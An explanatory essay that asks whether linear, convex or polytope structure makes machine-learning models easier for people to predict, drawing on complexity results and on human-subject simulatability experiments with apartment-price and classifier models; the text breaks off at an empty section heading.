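# Does linear or convex structure make a model's behavior easier to predict?

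## What it means to predict a model, and what linear, convex and polytope mean

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes numbers as input and returns a number or a category. Some models are short formulas, while others, such as large neural networks, perform billions of arithmetic steps for each answer. Interpretability research looks for models, or explanations of models, that people can understand. Much of it starts from the belief that some mathematical shapes, usually straight lines and flat-sided regions, are easier for people to understand than others. Testing this belief requires testing people, and one way is to measure whether they can predict what a model will do with a new or changed input.

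Suppose a model estimates the price of an apartment, in thousands of dollars, from two inputs:

price = 100 + 5 × (floor area in square meters) + 40 × (number of bathrooms)

For 60 square meters and one bathroom, the estimate is 100 + 300 + 40 = 440. Most readers can do this in their heads. They can also work out that a second bathroom would raise the estimate to 480, and that with one bathroom it reaches 500 at 72 square meters. The formula may be easy to predict because it is linear, or because it has two inputs, round numbers and a familiar subject.

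Researchers often attribute a linear model's predictability to its linearity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, counts a linear model as transparent because its error surface lets the user "understand how the model will act in every situation it may face". The error surface is the graph of a model's training error against its weights. Its shape shows where training will end up, but not what the finished model will output for a particular apartment. *Interpretable by Design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea from formulas to the numbers inside a network: "Convex, linear sets make for more interpretable parameter spaces".

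### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines the tasks in the apartment example as forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and has to state the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and has to say what must change for the model to give a different, specified output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reverses this second task by giving participants an edited input and asking them to predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. "Counterfactual simulation" now covers both versions, but they are not equally hard. Predicting the effect of a second bathroom takes one addition, while finding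 a change that raises the output from 440 to 500 means working backwards through the formula and has many right answers, such as adding 12 square meters, or 4 square meters and a bathroom.

Simulatability, in Hase and Bansal's sense, is how accurately people can predict a model's behavior. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used the word for whether a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's definition, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal. Someone might predict a system very well without calculating anything, and someone who has all the numbers might still make mistakes, so an accuracy score doesn't measure whether a person can work through the model's calculations.

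In either task, the target is the model's output, right or wrong. If the model predicts 440 for the 60-square-meter apartment and it sells for 600, a person who said 440 has simulated the model perfectly. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which deals with models that identify birds, points out that someone may name the bird correctly and fail to predict the model's mistake. When a model is nearly always right, anyone who knows the subject can score well on a careless test by giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing their test items between the model's correct and incorrect outputs. They also kept the explained examples separate from the ones people had to predict, since some explanations reveal the model's output.

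Predicting a model is different from following its advice or catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measures all three using apartment prices. Each person first guesses what the model will predict, then sees the prediction and estimates the real price. The gap between the guess and the prediction measures simulation, or how well the person predicts the model. The gap between the person's price estimate and the prediction measures how closely the person follows the model. For ordinary apartments, where the model does well, the second gap should be small. It should be large for unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where the model's price is much too high, because a large gap means the person has corrected the mistake. The toy formula returns 420 for an apartment of 40 square meters with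 three bathrooms. A person can check that arithmetic in a few seconds without learning whether anyone would pay 420 for the apartment.

"Trust" is an even looser term. Lipton notes that it may mean confidence that a model performs well, or willingness to hand over control to it. People can gain that confidence from a model's good track record without understanding how the model works.

### Linear, additive and convex

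A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A linear function with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 3 turns the input (4, 1) into 8 − 1 + 3 = 10. Increasing x₁ by 1 adds 2 to the output, whatever the starting point. Mathematicians call this function affine and use "linear" only when the constant is 0, but most people in machine learning call both linear. Many classifiers called linear also have an extra step at the end. Logistic regression, for example, puts the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Sums of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, so equal steps in the sum no longer make equal steps in the output, but the yes-or-no answer still changes exactly where the sum crosses a fixed value.

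An additive model puts a curve in place of each weight:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In the additive model β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), if β₀ is 1, f₁ squares its input and f₂ doubles its input, then (3, 2) gives 1 + 9 + 4 = 14. Because each input appears in only one term, moving x₁ from 3 to 4 adds 7 whatever x₂ is, though moving it from 4 to 5 adds 9. *BAM* (2026) gives the example of disease risk, where body-mass index contributes one score, every other feature contributes its own, and the total is the risk. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that the curves can be highly nonlinear. A model in which a bathroom is worth more in a large apartment than in a small one is not additive.

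Zhang and colleagues also warn that different sets of curves can produce the same outputs. For example, adding 5 to the first curve and subtracting 5 from the second leaves every sum unchanged. The ambiguity is worse when inputs largely duplicate one another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn how the world works from the curves, but any set with the right sums is enough to predict the model.

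Convexity is a property of sets and, in a related sense, of functions. A set C is convex if, for any x and y in C and any θ between 0 and 1,

θx + (1 − θ)y is also in C

A set is convex if going straight from one point in it to another never takes you outside it, as Davenport and Romberg explain in *Unconstrained optimization*. The numbers from 0 to 10 form a convex set. For example, 2 and 8 are in the set, and so is 5, which is halfway between them. If you remove everything between 4 and 6, the set is no longer convex, because 2 and 8 are still in it but 5 is not.

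A function f is convex if, for the same range of θ,

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y)

so that its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Take f(x) = x², which is 0 at 0 and 16 at 4. Halfway along, the line is at 8 and the function is at 4. Linear functions satisfy the condition too, with an equals sign, and for prediction that sign makes a great deal of difference. Two outputs of a linear function fix every output on the line between them. Two outputs of a convex function only put a ceiling on what lies between. Someone who knows that f is convex, with f(0) = 0 and f(4) = 16, can rule out 9 at the halfway point but cannot choose between 8, 4 and −20.

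The two senses of "convex" are related. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* shows that the inputs on which a convex function stays at or below a given level form a convex set. The inputs above that level don't always form one. For example, x² exceeds 4 on two separate intervals, below −2 and above 2.

A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

{x : Ax ≤ b}

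Each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, defines a flat boundary and keeps the points on one side of it. The inequalities x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 make a triangle. The point (3, 4) lies inside it, because 3 + 4 = 7, and (6, 5) lies outside, because the sum is 11. Boyd and Vandenberghe call such a set a polyhedron, and many authors use "polytope" only for bounded sets, but including unbounded sets is more convenient for neural networks, where some regions are unbounded. Every polytope is convex, but some convex sets, such as a disc, are not polytopes. The inequalities only determine which points belong to the set. They don't assign an output to any point, so a model is not linear just because its description includes polytopes.

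### Where the structure can sit

Such structure helps most directly when it is in the map from input to output, as in the apartment formula, because the person has to predict the output from the input. Networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are linear in pieces. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* describes such a network as a list of linear formulas, each valid on its own polytope of inputs.

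The structure may instead lie in the set of values that a model's parameters (its fitted numbers) or activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) can take. *Interpretable by Design* proposes confining vectors to the simplex, the set of lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The counterpart for matrices is the Birkhoff polytope, in which all entries are nonnegative and every row and every column adds up to 1. These sets are appealing because of their corners; at (1, 0, 0), a corner of the simplex, only one dimension is active and it is clear which one. The AI company DeepSeek instead uses the Birkhoff polytope to keep training stable. Its design, which *cmHC* (2026) describes, confines the matrices that mix parallel streams of features in a network to this polytope. The rest of the network is as nonlinear as before.

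Restricting a model's weights to the simplex implies little about its outputs. For example, the two weights in f(x) = 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ form a point of the simplex, but the model is neither linear nor additive, and moving from (2, 3) to (4, 3) raises its output from 5 to 14.

Finally, directions or regions in a network's activation space may stand for concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions, and *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends this idea to categories, which are represented as polytopes. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, ask whether the points that a network assigns to one class form a convex region. In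 the last layer they always do, because the final step of a standard classifier is a linear model, and linear models have convex decision regions. The same network's regions in input space may have dents or be split into several pieces, and someone predicting the network's answer from a photograph sees only the input.

A model can have any one of these kinds of structure without the others. The apartment formula is a linear map, but its weights are unrestricted and it has no inner layers. A language model may have clear concept directions and still produce outputs that no simple formula relates to the prompt.

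### The argument under test

Why should any of this help a person to predict? Lipton observed that many papers treat interpretability as an axiom and offer no further explanation. In full, the reasoning seems to need four premises:

1. The structure makes questions about the model cheap to calculate.
2. People predict a model by doing something like that calculation.
3. The calculation is small enough for a human mind.
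4. The inputs mean something to the person.

If all four hold, linear or convex structure ought to raise simulatability.

Mathematics gives plenty of support for the premise that linear or convex structure makes calculations easier. Boyd and Vandenberghe, for example, divide optimization problems into convex ones, which are easy, and nonconvex ones, which are hard. But while confining a matrix to the Birkhoff polytope helps with questions about the matrix, computing the network's output from its input takes about as much work as before.

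*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) proposes counting the operations a model performs on an input as a stand-in for the work a user must do in their head or with a calculator. The proposal relies on something like the psychological claim that people predict by calculating. It is reasonable if the user works through the model. But if someone predicts from similar cases they remember, or from a hunch about what the model is for, even a very small operation count might not help them much.

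Two models can be equally linear but differ greatly in size. A linear model with n inputs takes n multiplications and n additions, so the apartment formula takes four steps and a formula with 200 inputs takes 400. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes linear models as decomposable, meaning that a person can examine each part separately, because the sign and size of a weight show what its input contributes. But 200 clear parts may still be too many to add up, and for this reason Lipton denied that linear models are intrinsically interpretable. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory, though an item may be a chunk of several smaller ones. For example, CIAFBINSA can be read as nine letters or three agencies. It is hard to guess how many chunks a weighted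 sum contains without measuring it.

The premise that the inputs are meaningful is easy to overlook, because a person who is given the numbers can do the arithmetic without knowing what they measure. Slack and colleagues used synthetic data with letters for input names, to keep outside knowledge from affecting the answers. More often, though, the person starts with an apartment or a patient and has to work out the inputs first. That is possible with square meters and bathrooms. If the second input were "component 17", a statistical blend of forty measurements, the formula would still be linear, but an owner wondering about a second bathroom would not know how to use it.

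## What linear and convex structure makes easy for a computer

The linear model best supports the premise that structure makes calculation easy. An extra unit of an input has the same effect from any starting point, so three outputs are enough to recover the apartment formula. If the model returns 440 for 60 square meters and one bathroom, 445 for 61 square meters and one bathroom, and 480 for 60 square meters and two bathrooms, then the weights are 5 per square meter and 40 per bathroom, the constant is 100, and every other estimate can be calculated from these numbers. Recovering a linear model with n inputs takes n + 1 well-chosen outputs.

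Questions that involve a search take just as little computation. To find the highest estimate for any apartment of 30 to 100 square meters with one to three bathrooms, a computer sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the higher output, which gives 100 + 500 + 120 = 720. The best value for each input doesn't depend on the others, so a linear model with 200 inputs needs only 200 such decisions.

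### Tangents and chords

Knowing that a function is convex gives less than this, but still a good deal. Besides the ceiling that a chord puts on the values between two known points, there is a floor, because a convex function lies on or above each of its tangents:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes at x, one for each input. Suppose someone knows only that f is convex, that f(2) = 4 with a slope of 4, and that f(4) = 16 with a slope of 8. At 3, both tangents are at 8 and the chord is at 10, so f(3) is at least 8 and at most 10. (The function is x², so f(3) is 9.) Beyond the known points, there is only a lower bound. The tangent at 4 shows that f(6) is at least 32, but f(6) could be 1,000.

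Where the tangent is flat, the inequality becomes f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y, so x is a lowest point of the whole function. A computer can therefore minimize a convex function by going downhill until it can go no further. On a function with several dips, the same method may stop in a dip that isn't the lowest.

Tangents can also settle some counterfactual questions. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers "yes" whenever a convex function f of that number is above 0. If f is 6 and its slope is 2 at some input, the tangent there reaches 0 only after the input falls by 3. Because f never drops below its tangent, no smaller change can turn the "yes" into a "no". *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) derives guarantees of this kind for neural networks, using a direct formula that takes almost no time to compute. The guarantees cover only one of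 the two answers, which is "yes" in this example. Where f is below 0, the tangent still gives only a lower bound, so it can't rule out f rising above 0 and changing the answer.

Upper bounds on a convex function take more computation when there are many inputs. Chords bound the function only between known points, so bounding it over a whole box of inputs (a range for each input) requires its value at every corner. A box with d inputs has 2^d corners, which is 4 for two inputs and 1,048,576 for twenty.

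### Finding the maximum

The same number appears when a computer looks for the highest output. A convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, but *Inscribed ball and enclosing box methods for the convex maximization problem* points out that there can be many local maxima and that standard methods may fail to find the highest. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs between 0 and 1, is convex. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₂ is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x₂ is 1. The best setting of one input therefore depends on the other, so settling each input separately no longer works.

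With d inputs, finding the maximum may mean checking all 2^d corners. Konno (1980), in *Maximizing a Convex Quadratic Function over a Hypercube*, called this a "classical and tough combinatorial problem" and proposed a way to avoid checking them all. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size) could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems in polynomial time. No such method is known, and most computer scientists assume that none exists.

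It can also be hard to tell whether a function is convex. Testing whether a cubic polynomial is convex over a box is NP-hard even when all the numbers involved are small, according to *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (2018). Anyone who needs convexity is therefore better off using a function that is convex by construction.

One way to build it in is to take the largest of several linear formulas:

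f(x) = max(a₁·x + b₁, …, a₁₀₀·x + b₁₀₀)

With 20 inputs, this function has 2,100 fitted numbers, which a computer handles easily. Minimizing the function is a linear program, a standard problem with fast solvers. The computer can even find the maximum over a box quickly, because it can maximize each of the 100 formulas separately and keep the largest result, without checking a million corners. But nobody could predict the function's behavior just by reading the numbers. To find a single output, a person would have to work out all 100 formulas or find a way to rule most of them out, and an extra unit of the seventh input might change the output at any of 100 different rates. Because the function is convex, the person does know that the slope never decreases as the seventh input rises and the others stay fixed, so once the output starts to rise, it will keep rising. This helps the person predict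 the direction of a change, but hardly helps with its size.

### Input-convex neural networks

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, showed how to build convexity into a deep network. Each layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = g(Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢy + bᵢ)

where y is the network's input and zᵢ holds the values of the previous layer. The first layer has no W term, and the last z is the output. The weights W carry values from one layer to the next, while the weights V feed the original input directly into each layer. If every number in every W is zero or positive, and g is convex and never decreases (ReLU qualifies), then the output is a convex function of y. The numbers in V and b can have any sign.

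The proof uses two facts about convex functions. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and a convex function that never decreases, applied to a convex function, gives another convex function. The first layer applies ReLU to linear formulas, which produces hinges, flat on one side and sloping upward on the other. The next layer adds nonnegative multiples of these hinges to a linear formula from the direct connections, then applies ReLU again. Each layer's outputs are therefore convex, however many layers there are.

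A negative weight can make a convex function nonconvex. The function ReLU(y − 1) + 2 × ReLU(−y) is convex, since it falls to 0 at y = 0, stays there until y = 1, and then rises. If the 2 is changed to −2, the function equals −2 at y = −1 and still equals 0 at y = 0 and y = 1. The chord from y = −1 to y = 1 is then at −1 halfway along, below the function's value of 0, so the function is no longer convex. The condition that g never decreases matters too. Absolute value is convex but decreases for negative numbers. Although x² − 1 is convex, its absolute value is not, because it has a bump between its two lowest points.

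Amos and colleagues wanted convexity because it makes computation easier. In their main applications, the network scores an input together with a candidate answer, and the prediction is the candidate with the lowest score. They also designed a version that is convex only in the candidate, which is enough to make the search for the lowest score a convex problem. A person simulating such a model would have to carry out this search as well as calculate the scores. Amos and colleagues found the exact solution impractical even for a computer, so they used approximations.

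Input-convex networks can still be complicated. With enough layers and units, they can approximate any convex function as closely as desired. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) uses this result to justify modeling the safe operating region of a power grid with such a network. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that every input-convex network made of ReLU units is a maximum of linear formulas, but the list of formulas may be far too long to write out. Adding up n hinges is the same as taking the largest of 2^n sums, one for each way of including or leaving out each hinge's linear formula. With 30 hinges there are over a billion sums, so going through them one by one is no longer a shortcut.

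Minimizing such a network still takes polynomial time. But someone predicting the effect of an edit might prefer to know the steepest slope, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. How hard that is to compute depends on how one measures the size of an edit. If the size is the sum of the absolute changes to the separate inputs, computing the steepest slope takes polynomial time. For ordinary straight-line distance, Das and colleagues proved that computing it is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer, so the running time almost certainly involves the network's size raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs. Under a standard conjecture, checking all the linear pieces by brute force is essentially the best possible method.

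Unrestricted ReLU networks are harder to analyze. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard with one hidden layer, and that the problem moves up a hierarchy of harder classes with each added layer. So convexity removes some of the difficulty of analyzing neural networks, most clearly for questions about the lowest output.

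### Explaining a classifier's answer

Researchers have also studied how hard it is to compute explanations of a model's individual answers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. For a given question about a model, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first class of models. The models they study take yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no.

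Imagine a lender that gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. This is a linear classifier, a linear model followed by a threshold. An applicant with everything but a guarantor has 10 points and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues study three main questions, which for this applicant work out as follows:

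- **Smallest change.** How few inputs have to change to flip the answer? One: without the job, the total is 5.
- **Smallest sufficient set.** How few inputs guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? Two: the job and the savings make 8 points, while the job alone makes only 5.
- **Counting completions.** If we fix some inputs, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? With the job fixed, 7 of the 8 combinations do.

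For linear classifiers, the smallest change and the smallest sufficient set are both easy to find. The computer sorts the inputs by how much each one contributes to the current answer and works down the list. Counting the combinations that pass has no such shortcut, because whether a combination passes depends on its total. Counting is easier for a decision tree, which sorts inputs into branches that don't overlap, so the computer can add up the counts from each branch. But finding the tree's smallest sufficient set may require searching an enormous number of possible sets.

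The table combines these results with some from *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024), which addresses some of the same questions for all inputs at once. The tree column also covers decision diagrams in which branches can merge and no path tests the same input feature twice.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree or diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, one input | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
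| Smallest sufficient set, one input | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set, all inputs | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" to an NP-complete question but has no known fast way to find one. The same is true of a "no" to a coNP-complete question. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder still, since even checking a proposed solution is hard, and #P-complete questions require counting the solutions to an NP problem. In this table, networks are never easier than linear classifiers, but whether linear classifiers are easier than trees depends on the question.

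Barceló and colleagues also found differences that the table doesn't show. In polynomial time, a computer can closely approximate the count for a linear classifier, or compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, it can do neither for networks in polynomial time. For networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is easier with 6 layers than with 36, assuming that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse.

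A sufficient set for all inputs is a set of features that determines the model's answer in every case, so finding the smallest one means finding out which features ever matter. A linear classifier's weights don't always show this directly. Suppose the lender gives 4 points each for the job, savings and home and 1 for the guarantor, still with a threshold of 6. Without a guarantor the total is 0, 4, 8 or 12, and with one it is 1, 5, 9 or 13. The guarantor never changes the decision, even though its weight is positive. To find out whether a feature matters, a computer has to check whether any combination of the other weights lands just short of the threshold, which is a hard problem when there are many large, irregular weights. The difficulty comes from the threshold, because a guarantor always adds one point to the score itself.

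### Probabilities, curves and votes

A set of facts that guarantees the answer without exception can be very large, so *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) considers sets that fix the answer with some chosen probability. Adding a fact to a set can lower this probability. In the original lending rule, half of the 16 possible applicants get a loan, but only 3 of the 8 without a guarantor do, so fixing the fact that our successful applicant has no guarantor makes a loan less likely. Because adding facts can lower the probability, even finding a set from which nothing can be dropped is NP-hard for one input to a decision tree. If the probability is averaged over all inputs, adding facts never lowers it, and such a set can be found in polynomial time for decision trees. If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, this can be done in polynomial time for neural networks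 too.

How hard an additive model is to explain depends on the separate curve it has for each input and on the values the inputs can take, though many researchers regard such models as nearly as transparent as linear ones. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient set is easy if the computer can find the highest and lowest point of each curve. It can do so when each input has a short list of possible values, or when the curves are splines, which consist of simple polynomial pieces. But if each curve is a neural network and its input can take any value in a range, finding the smallest change is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient set is coNP-hard.

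It is easier to decide whether an input ever matters for spline curves when the inputs are continuous. The other inputs can bring the total arbitrarily close to the threshold, so an input is irrelevant only if its curve is zero everywhere. With whole points, as in the guarantor's case, the problem stays hard. The threshold also affects Shapley values, a popular way to divide the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs. Computing them takes polynomial time for spline models that return a number, but is #P-complete if the model turns that number into a yes or a no.

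Combining just two linear models can undo the computational benefits of linearity. Suppose two linear classifiers have the same weights, one accepts totals of at least 50, the other accepts totals of at most 50, and a case is approved only if both accept it. The approved cases form a polytope described by two inequalities. Yet with yes-or-no inputs, deciding whether any case is approved means deciding whether some of the weights add up to exactly 50. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete for large sets of large weights. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses subset sum to prove that the smallest-change problem is NP-complete even for two linear classifiers voting together. For a fixed number of decision trees voting together, both the smallest-change problem and counting can still be solved in polynomial time.

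### Growth rates and small models

These theorems all describe how a computer's work grows in the worst case as models get larger, so they don't set a limit on what a person can do. Sorting 200 contributions by hand is tedious, even though a computer can do it easily in polynomial time. Counting completions is #P-complete for linear classifiers, but a person can count the eight combinations in the lender's rule with a pencil. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to people.

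The table omits forward simulation, which would not separate the models. A linear classifier, a decision tree and a ReLU network all compute the output for a given input in polynomial time, since even the network only has to multiply and add through its layers. For a person, though, a rule with four weights is easier to simulate than a network with a million. We cannot infer from a complexity class how well a person handles four weights compared with a four-question tree, or with twenty weights.

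## Predicting a linear model from its weights: the experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how much harder it is to predict a linear model with eight weights than one with two. Their four experiments, published in full in 2021, had 3,800 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered each experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and involved apartments on the Upper West Side of New York that sold for $1.2 million on average.

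About a fifth of these participants had no model to help them. The others all saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. It had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × (number of bathrooms) + $1,000 × (floor area in square feet) − $260,000

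The researchers kept these three numbers in the eight-input model and fitted six more weights. Both models were linear and nearly equal in accuracy. For the main test, the researchers picked ten ordinary apartments on which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

Participants first studied ten apartments and saw the model's prediction and the real price of each. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. The table shows the average gap between their guesses and the model's predictions.

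| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight inputs | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the weights cut the error by more than a third when the model had two inputs, but didn't reduce it when the model had eight. People who saw the complete eight-input formula did worse than the other three groups combined, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same pattern. With two inputs, the error was $12,000 when the weights were visible and $20,000 when they were hidden. With eight inputs, it was $26,000 when they were visible and $22,000 when they were hidden.

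Even the best group made larger errors than correct arithmetic would produce. One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 1,080 square feet, so the formula gives 350,000 + 1,080,000 − 260,000 = $1,170,000. Anyone who does this sum should be at most $50,000 away from the model's prediction, even after rounding to the nearest $100,000. The group's average error of $132,000 means that many people either skipped the sum or got it wrong. They had little reason to be careful, since everyone received the same payment however well they guessed. We also can't tell from the averages whether everyone estimated roughly or half calculated exactly and half guessed wildly, and the researchers didn't record how people reached their answers.

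In a small pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price each apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave prices closer to the model's than the other groups did. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were using them to value the next apartment. If so, people can learn a short linear formula well enough to apply it without looking at it.

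The eight-input formula gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants could easily have taken this for a mistake, so some of the extra error may come from this weight rather than from the number of weights.

### Visible weights and large mistakes

At the end of the first two experiments, participants saw two unusual apartments that the model priced much too high. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula values it at $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 is for bathrooms.

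People who saw the weights gave less accurate prices for the real apartment than people who didn't, and their own estimates for the invented one were closer to the model's inflated price. The second experiment found the same two results. The researchers had expected visible weights to help people notice the problem, since the large weight on bathrooms was on the screen.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The extra numbers may have cluttered the screen and drawn attention away from the odd layout. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which was still in view when they estimated the real price. Those who could see the two weights had guessed the prediction fairly well, so their anchor would have been too high. Those who couldn't see any weights wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed too low,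 which may have helped them reach more sensible prices.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw any model, and visible weights did no harm. In the fourth, 800 people were no longer asked to guess the model's prediction, so they couldn't anchor on that guess. Half of them also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people valued the invented apartment at $1.43 million on average if they could see the weights and $1.32 million if they couldn't. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The fourth experiment fits the clutter explanation better, because visible weights still did harm without the anchor and the warning removed the difference. Anchoring may still have added to the problem in the first two experiments.

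On ordinary apartments, the form of the model made little difference to people's own price estimates. In the first experiment, the average error was $232,000 to $248,000 in the four groups with a model and $331,000 in the group without one. People followed the two-input model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights, even though they could predict its output much better.

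### Working through a model by hand

Participants in the apartment experiments could calculate or guess, but Slack and colleagues (2019) gave theirs worksheets. They recruited 1,000 people through the online platform Prolific and analyzed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network, all with two, three or five inputs.

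Participants got the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they calculated the weighted sum and put the total into the formula for the S-shaped curve, which they could type into Google's search bar. If the result was at least 0.5, the answer was "yes". For the network, they repeated the multiplying and adding for every unit, on a worksheet with one page per layer. After answering, participants learned that one input had changed and had to give the new answer. For the logistic regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet to redo them on.

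The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These scores overstate how many people worked out the answer. If everyone who couldn't work it out guessed at random, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% had worked it out, because half of the other 73% would be right by luck. By the same reasoning, about 54% worked out the tree's answer and 20% worked out the network's.

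People did better with the tree than with the logistic regression on both questions. On the original input, the logistic regression's lead over the network was small enough to be due to chance. Its lead was clearer on the changed input, where people did no better with the network than by guessing.

The second question should have been easy for the linear classifier. On one five-input worksheet, the first input had a weight of 0.2, so lowering that input by 10 lowers the total by 2, whatever the other inputs are. The S-shaped curve can be ignored, since it passes 0.5 exactly when the total passes 0. Someone with the right total therefore needs only one multiplication and one subtraction. But of the 592 people who got the logistic regression's first answer right, only 425, or 72%, also got the second right, compared with 83% for the tree and 61% for the network. Some of these people had guessed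 the first answer correctly without ever having the right total, which lowers all three figures. Even so, many people seem to have missed the shortcut or made a mistake using it. The shortcut wasn't on the worksheet, so people who know how linear models work might do much better.

### Is it linearity or length?

The tree's success counts against the idea that linearity is what makes a model easy to predict. A decision tree isn't linear, since its output jumps whenever an input crosses one of its boundaries. But at each step the person only has to check whether one number is above or below another, and they can ignore most of the tree because an input follows a single path through it. In the logistic regression, every input with a nonzero weight affects the total, and one multiplication error can change the answer. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) is devoted to comparing weights with rules.

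Slack and colleagues hoped that their operation count would predict how well people did with any type of model. In one of their trees, an input that reaches its answer after 5 levels takes 17 operations, and one that takes 10 levels needs 32. People took longer as the number of operations increased. Their accuracy clearly fell as paths through the trees got longer, but it showed no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the networks.

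The operation counts also don't show why people did better with logistic regression than with networks. The two types had no operation counts in common, so the difference could come from the kind of model or from the amount of work. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the study had no linear model or tree of that size for comparison. Telling the two explanations apart would require a logistic regression with dozens of inputs or a network small enough to finish in a few steps.

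The apartment experiments give better evidence on how the number of inputs matters. When the weights were visible, people's average error in predicting the model nearly doubled from the two-input model to the eight-input one. So a linear model can be hard for people to predict even when they can see every weight. But the experiments can't show whether a linear model is easier to predict than a curved one of the same size, because they tested only linear models.

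### A straight line in place of a curve

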